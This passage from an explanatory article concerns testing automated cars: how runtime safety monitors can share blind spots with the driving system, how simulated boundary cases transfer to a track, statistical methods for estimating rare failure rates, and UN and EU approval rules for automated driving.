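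The F-16 also has an easier problem than a driverless car, because the ground doesn't move and climbing away from it is nearly always safe. A car has no comparable escape maneuver. Stopping can block a fire engine, and swerving can hit a cyclist.

### When the monitor has the same blind spot

A monitor can protect only against dangers that its envelope accounts for and its sensors can detect. Auto GCAS checks for terrain but not other aircraft, so the Air Force added a separate system to prevent midair collisions. A monitor that relies on a stored map would also miss a mast built after the map was made.

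Like the control barrier function described earlier, the car's monitor acts too late on a wet road. It intervenes 32.6 metres from the obstacle, but the car needs 59 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 14.6 metres per second (52 km/h). Whoever left grip out of the test plan probably left it out of the monitor too, so the tests miss the hazard and the monitor doesn't prevent the collision.

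Recognition can fail across a whole fleet at once. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), they either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. In the cars that failed to recognise the zone, an ODD monitor using the same recognition software would have missed it too. Waymo suspended freeway driving, improved the recognition and the priorities, and used operational measures to keep cars out of planned construction zones. The operational measures work even when a car fails to recognise the cones, but they cover only announced closures.

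Separate sensors and separately written assumptions make shared blind spots less likely. A monitor can also check for effects instead of causes. If a car commands braking of 6 metres per second squared and slows at only 4, the road is slippery, and the monitor can increase its required distance even if nobody listed the cause, such as rain, ice or spilled oil. But the car gets that evidence only when it brakes hard, which may be too late. It gets no warning of the ladder, because it slows as expected until the collision.

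## What boundary tests show about the real machine

Nearly all the boundary cases in the earlier sections came from simulators. Before using them as evidence about a real vehicle, testers have to check that the vehicle behaves the same way on a road, work out how often such cases occur in traffic, and find out whether the results still hold after the next software update.

### A simulated pedestrian and a real dummy

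In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested boundary cases from a simulator on a real car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The car, a Lincoln MKZ running a 2019 version of Baidu's Apollo software, turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossing its path stopped partway and then walked on.

The scenario had three parameters: the delay between the car setting off and the pedestrian starting to walk (7 to 15 seconds), the distance the pedestrian walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds). A run failed if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre and its side only 0.95 metres, so this limit is much stricter beside the car than in front of it.

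The simulator contained a digital copy of the site, built from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs. Of 1,294 test cases drawn at random, about 2 per cent failed. Most failures lay close together in the scenario space. Others needed a long delay before the pedestrian started, which was harder to reproduce with the track equipment.

Fremont and colleagues picked seven cases for the track: two that had failed, three that had passed but lay close to failures, and two surrounded by other passes. A motor pulled a dummy across the road, and somebody started it by hand when a countdown ran out. Eight people needed half a day to set this up and another half day for about 25 runs. The table gives the smallest distance between the two centres, in metres:

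| Test case | In the simulator | On the track | Track failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| Failure 2 | 1.91 | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| Near failure 1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| Near failure 2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| Near failure 3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| Clear pass 1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
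| Clear pass 2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

The paper reports that 5 of 8 unsafe runs (62.5 per cent) and 14 of 15 safe runs (93.3 per cent) transferred to the track. In one of the five unsafe runs that transferred, the car braked, crept forward while the dummy paused, and hit it.

The experiment shows that a simulator can lead testers to a real collision, but it provides little evidence of how reliably. Even if the runs were independent, 5 out of 8 would be compatible with a true rate of about 24 to 91 per cent, and they weren't independent, since all eight came from two test cases. Counting by test case is safer but leaves very little data. Three of the seven cases failed at least once on the track. If the simulator had no predictive value, there would still be a one in seven chance that both cases that failed in simulation were among those three. The experiment also had no comparison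 group of randomly chosen track tests.

The 93.3 per cent figure is also partly due to luck. In 17 of the 23 runs, the real car stayed farther from the dummy than the simulated one had, so the simulator mostly overstated the danger. If it had mostly understated the danger, fewer of the passes would have held up with the real car.

Recordings from the car helped explain the six failures. In four, the planning software kept switching between giving way and going first. In one, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the collision, the perception software had lost track of the dummy for at least a second.

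### Why cases at the edge transfer worst

The two simulated failures broke the limit by 27 and 59 centimetres. On the track, the distance in the first varied by more than 4 metres from run to run, so a 27-centimetre failure was unlikely to repeat in every run.

The closing-car example shows the effect more generally. Suppose the real car's margin differs from the simulated one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 metres:

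| Starting gap | Simulated margin | Chance that the real car fails |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0.5 m | 40% |
| 41.5 m | 2 m | 16% |
| 43.5 m | 4 m | 2% |
| 49.5 m | 10 m | almost none |

This is awkward for limit-testing, which seeks out the cases in the top row. But a simulator that is often wrong about the case at 40 metres may still place the boundary within a metre or two of its true position. Comparing margins, or the positions of the boundaries found in simulation and on the track, is therefore a fairer way to judge a simulator than counting matching verdicts. A simulated pass is also better evidence if its margin is larger than the measured differences between simulator and track.

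To measure those differences, Fremont and colleagues fed the actual timings from four track runs back into the simulator and simulated each run five times. This removed any error from starting the dummy by hand. They compared the drives using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the largest mismatch in place or time. Two drives have a distance of 1 if they are identical except for being 1 metre apart at one point, or if they are identical except that one runs a second behind the other throughout.

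On average, the real drives were between 5 and 11 units from their simulated copies. The five copies of one drive were between 1 and 4 units from each other even though the simulator was deterministic, so some of the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. If testers could guarantee a small upper bound on the distance between real and simulated drives, a property that held in the simulator by a large enough margin would also hold on the road. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough to provide this guarantee. For instance, the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope well.

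Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, has since built such a comparison into its procedure. Under its *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), a carmaker first checks its simulation against its own physical tests, then uses the simulation to predict a colour rating for each cell in a grid of test cases. Euro NCAP picks some cells at random, obtains the simulated data for them and runs the same tests physically.

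Choosing cells at random improves on GoMentum's hand-picked cases because the carmaker can't steer the check towards cells its simulator handles well. If a tenth of the predictions were wrong, ten random cells would have a 65 per cent chance of including at least one wrong prediction, and twenty would have 88 per cent. The procedure produces consumer ratings and has no legal force, but a regulator or a customer could copy it.

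### From a boundary to a failure rate

In the GoMentum scenario, Fremont and colleagues drew the delays and distances evenly from ranges they had chosen. Real pedestrians don't behave that way, so the 2 per cent of simulated runs that failed is not a failure rate for real traffic. To find that rate, a tester needs a traffic model, f(x), which gives the probability of each test case x on real roads.

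The simplest estimate comes from drawing test cases from f and counting the failures. If the true failure probability is p, the relative error after n runs is typically

√((1 − p) / np)

If a failure happens once in 10,000 cut-ins, estimating its rate with an error of 10 per cent takes about a million runs. About 100 of those runs fail, and the rest add almost nothing to the estimate.

Importance sampling draws the cases from another distribution, q, in which dangerous cases are more common, and then corrects for the exaggeration:

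estimate of p = (1/n) Σ I(x<sub>i</sub>) f(x<sub>i</sub>) / q(x<sub>i</sub>)

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the i-th test case, and I is 1 if the system failed and 0 if it passed. The ratio f/q is the weight. If the tester draws a case 500 times as often as it occurs in traffic, each failure on that case counts as 1/500 of a failure.

A map of the performance boundary is a good guide for choosing q. Suppose a map for cut-ins at various speeds shows failures only at gaps below 40 metres, and in the traffic model, 1 cut-in in 1,000 is that close. The tester uses half of 1,000 runs to test these short gaps. Each of those runs has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and each run with a longer gap has a weight of about 2. If 100 of the short-gap runs fail and no others do, the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 1 failure in 5,000 cut-ins. Plain sampling would need more than half a million runs to be as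 precise.

If the car meets a cut-in every 50 kilometres, this scenario alone causes one failure every 250,000 kilometres. A failure here means leaving the safe envelope, which is much more common than a crash.

Because the other runs carry large weights, one unexpected failure at a long gap adds 2/1,000 to the estimate and makes it 11 times as large. The failure may be a fluke or the first sign of a fault that the map missed, and the tester has to run more cases there to find out. Skipping long gaps would avoid the jump in the estimate but would also hide any such fault.

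### Reaching rare failures in stages

Subset simulation needs no map beforehand. It splits a rare failure into a chain of less rare events, each of which a tester can estimate with a modest number of runs:

1. Draw 1,000 test cases from the traffic model, run them and sort them by margin. The margin that the worst 100 stay below becomes the first threshold.
2. Starting from those 100, make new cases by small random changes until there are 1,000 below the threshold. Accept a change only if the new case also lies below it. If the new case is rarer in traffic than the old one, accept it only with a probability equal to the ratio of their frequencies. After a rejected change, count the old case again.
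3. Take the worst 100 of these to set the next threshold, and repeat until a tenth or more of the cases at some level are failures.

Accepting and rejecting changes in this way is called Markov chain Monte Carlo. It keeps the cases at each level in the same proportions as in real traffic below that threshold. With invented margins, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Cases drawn from | Worst tenth lie below | Share of all cut-ins |
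|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all cut-ins | 30 m | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | margins below 30 m | 14 m | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | margins below 14 m | 5 m | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | margins below 5 m | 0 m | 1 in 10,000 |

Four levels of 10 per cent each reach a probability of 1 in 10,000 in roughly 4,000 runs. Even if all the runs at each level were independent, the combined error would be about 19 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the million plain runs above. Plain sampling needs about 280,000 runs for a 19 per cent error, so the saving would be a factor of about 70, rather than the 250 obtained by comparing with a million runs.

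The runs after the first level aren't independent, because each new case differs only slightly from an earlier one. This means 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 independent draws. If they are worth only 250 independent draws at each of the last three levels, the error rises to about 34 per cent. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 would then be compatible with a true probability from about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 30,000.

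Separate failure regions are a worse problem because the stated error doesn't account for missing one. In the earlier example of late braking and parked trailers, if none of the worst 100 cases at the first level involves a trailer, later levels will probably never reach one, and the estimate will then cover only late braking. Repeating the procedure with new random draws gives some protection, since very different answers would show that something is missing.

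The method is already in use. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Ji and colleagues (2025), who learned a distribution of car-following situations from recorded traffic and applied subset simulation to a driving system without needing to know its inner workings. Testers at the carmaker Song and colleagues studied said they used similar techniques, and that scenarios with many parameters were the main obstacle.

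### When the traffic model is wrong

Both methods estimate how often the system would fail in the traffic that f describes. If an engineer models the gap at cut-in as a normal distribution with an average of 100 metres and a standard deviation of 20 metres, about 1 cut-in in 800 has a gap below 39.5 metres. With a standard deviation of 22 metres, the proportion is about 1 in 340. The two models would be hard to tell apart from a few hundred recorded cut-ins, but their estimated failure rates differ by a factor of 2.4.

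More simulation doesn't reduce this error, because every run relies on the same model. Reducing it requires more traffic data, especially on close cut-ins. Importance sampling does make the error easy to examine, because the results of the runs don't depend on f. The tester can recalculate the weights for several plausible traffic models without new simulations and report the range of answers instead of one figure.

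Traffic also reacts to the automated car. A driver who sees it braking early may cut in closer than drivers did in the recordings. For dangerous moments, the model also has to specify what several neighbouring cars do over many seconds, which is much harder than choosing one gap.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) addressed that last difficulty in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. A learning program controls the cars around the system under test and determines when one of them should make a dangerous move. The program learns very little from ordinary driving because almost every moment is harmless. They therefore removed the harmless moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, hence "dense" in the title. During a test, the other cars drive normally until the program intervenes. Importance-sampling weights correct for each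 intervention, so the resulting crash rate applies to ordinary traffic.

They reported that this made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also drove a real car on test tracks among simulated traffic. This setup tests the real brakes and steering, but it tests the car's sensing only to the extent that the software simulates it. The crash rate is also only as accurate as the model of ordinary driving used to calculate the weights.

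### Old tests and new software

Suppose engineers release an update after the testers have found a set of boundary cases, made a comparison with the track and estimated a failure rate. The three lane-changing systems described at the start are one example of why testers should be wary of re-using tests, and *Tests für automatisierte und autonome Fahrsysteme* (Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt, 2021) explains the reasoning.

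One test is better than another when the tester has more reason to expect it to find a fault. Testers of ordinary software try the largest permitted number or an empty list because programs have often failed on these inputs. Without such an expectation, every test of a given type is equally likely to find a fault, and the tester might as well pick at random.

Pretschner and colleagues point out that a good test for one car, such as a VW Beetle, is not automatically a good test for another, such as a Ferrari. In their example, a lane-change assistant pulls in too close behind another car. The engineers make the planner more cautious, so that it changes lanes only into large gaps. When they repeat the test, the car stays in its lane and passes, but the test no longer measures the distance that the assistant keeps during a lane change.

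Pretschner and colleagues argue that testing whether the car stays in its lane in this situation is no more informative than testing any of the many other situations in which it would also stay there. No written requirement describes exactly this situation, and such assistants often have no explicit specification.

That reply is convincing against using the old tests as the main evidence for a new version. It is weaker against repeating a test for a fault that has already occurred, because a later update might make the planner's choices riskier again and repeating the old case takes one simulation. Pretschner and colleagues themselves accept regression tests, which check functions that an update was not supposed to change. But those functions are hard to identify in a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering, because retraining can alter its behaviour anywhere.

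Fixed test sets also let buyers compare cars under the same conditions, although manufacturers will tune their cars to the tests. Old boundary cases make good starting points for a new search. Recorded drives can reveal gaps in the experts' list of scenarios. A program sorts the drives into groups of similar situations, and testers check whether each group has a counterpart on the list. The recordings can also show whether a scenario needs to include a parameter such as road wetness. Pretschner and colleagues see this as the main value of recorded drives.

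Estimating a failure rate requires a random sample of traffic, so their objection that replaying such drives amounts to random testing also doesn't apply when that is the aim. The sample has to be unbiased, and the simulated road users have to react to the car.

Overlaying the maps of two versions, as Tu and colleagues did, shows where an update made things worse. The comparison also works for a test case that only one version has run. If the old version's surrogate model predicts a margin of 5 to 7 metres and the new version runs the case with a margin of 3 metres, the margin has probably fallen by at least 2 metres.

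### What testers at one carmaker think of the research

Song and colleagues asked people who test automated driving at a long-established carmaker what they needed, searched the literature for answers and went back to ask whether those answers would help. (Two of the four researchers work for Volvo Cars.) Four practitioners proposed 12 questions, and five rated them from 1 to 5. These are some of the ratings:

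| Question | Average rating |
|---|---|
| How does the system's architecture affect testing? | 4.4 |
| How can a tester argue that the testing of an end-to-end system is complete? | 4.4 |
| How can a tester show that a simulation is credible and manage its gap to reality? | 4.2 |
| How can safety evidence carry over between fast software updates? | 3.8 |
| Which measures of coverage define "enough testing"? | 2.8 |

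An end-to-end system uses one learned model to get from sensor data to driving, so testers can't check perception and planning separately. A search on the two questions at the top found 1,389 papers, of which 17 were relevant. Sixteen of the 17 propose ways of generating dangerous scenarios. Only one addresses completeness, by collecting recorded examples of each driving skill and generating plausible variations of them. The practitioners thought this matched their own work, but it doesn't establish what level of coverage they should aim for or how coverage relates to safety.

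A group of 21 practitioners then heard a summary of each paper. They considered CCTest, which computes the hardest manageable cases at junctions, highly valuable because systems differ most visibly near their safety limits. They doubted that changing individual pixels in a camera image corresponds to anything a real camera records. They found a method that prints a disruptive pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt highly relevant, because they had seen clothing colours make the software partly or completely miss pedestrians.

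The practitioners' own equipment was often the obstacle. Many of their scenarios were recordings that they could not freely modify, so they couldn't yet run a large search over parameters. Several methods also needed a chain of tools that would be hard to integrate with their existing ones. The practitioners asked for a common framework for comparing methods.

This evidence comes from one company, the ratings come from five people, and the 21 people who judged the methods saw presentations but did not try them. The imbalance in the literature is harder to dismiss. Researchers have produced many ways to find another failure, but the testers most wanted to know when they could stop testing.

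### What approval rules ask for

The United Nations rules on automated driving, adopted in June 2026, leave much of that question to the manufacturer. They consist of two matching texts under two treaties, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer with approval in one can sell its system in the others. The United States, Canada and China voted for the version under the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

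Neither vote made the rules binding at once. The 1958 version will be UN Regulation No. 185, according to a United Nations notice (2026). The UN received the draft on 28 July 2026, and member countries had six months from the notification to object. The secretary of the UN working party told AFP that he expected the regulation to enter into force in January 2027.

Manufacturers have to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to the summary in *ADS* (2026) on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs. They also need an audited safety management system, a safety case and a way to monitor vehicles after release. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an account of the draft by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs,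 the Japanese co-chair of the group that wrote the rules said the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass marks. UN Regulation 157 takes a different approach and uses numerical driver models.

Simulation results count only if the manufacturer can show that the simulator is credible. UN News reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. For the GoMentum experiment, that documentation would have to mention the uphill slope.

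Much will depend on how authorities interpret the criteria. The working party has been drafting guidance on what evidence to provide, so that authorities in different countries apply the rules consistently. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a draft for the working party's September 2026 session.

The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), devote part of an annex to judging whether a manufacturer's simulation tools are credible. They also list scenarios, including cut-ins and a stationary obstacle that appears when the car ahead changes lanes. The EU has limited registrations to 1,500 a year for each vehicle type.

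The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment now in force, prepares for lifting that limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. It prescribes physical situations in some detail, such as an object behind a bend, on a ramp or within a metre of the ramp's end. The manufacturer specifies the smallest road user the system can detect and the distance at which it reacts. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and can demand further scenarios.

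One clause requires the parking system to avoid all collisions with people or objects in its direction of travel, with no exception for a person who steps out too late. A car that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop from 30 km/h, but only 2 metres from 10 km/h. The manufacturer chooses the top speed, so the practical way to meet the clause is to set it low enough that the avoidability limit is almost at the bumper.

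In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, so no federal approval authority examines a simulation report before sale. The road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), asked for public comments on the draft UN text in January, partly to decide how the text might relate to future American rules. NHTSA's third twice-yearly *Report to Congress* describes rulemaking still under way.

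### Questions to ask about a test report

A safety case needs claims that an outsider can check. For the closing-car example, one might read: "In this software release, on dry motorways, with the car at 30 metres per second and the slower one at 20, the car keeps a one-second gap whenever the starting gap is at least 42 metres. In 30 randomly chosen cases, the margin on the track was never more than 2 metres smaller than in simulation." A claim such as "We ran ten million simulated tests" is not enough, because it could be true of any system.

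Others could repeat those 30 cases or test different ones. They could also calculate that 30 cases without an exception support only the claim that the difference exceeds 2 metres in fewer than about one case in ten.

These questions help in judging such a report:

- Which software release and which operating conditions do the results cover, and did the testers search again after the last update?
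- Who chose the safe envelope, and could any vehicle with the same brakes have passed the failed tests?
- How many runs, and how many different test cases, lie behind each percentage?
- Who picked the track tests, and did they pick them before seeing the results?
- How far apart were the simulated and real margins, and how much did repeated runs of one case vary?
- If the report gives a failure rate, which traffic data does it rest on, and how much does the rate change under another plausible traffic model?
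- Which conditions did the simulator hold constant or leave out?
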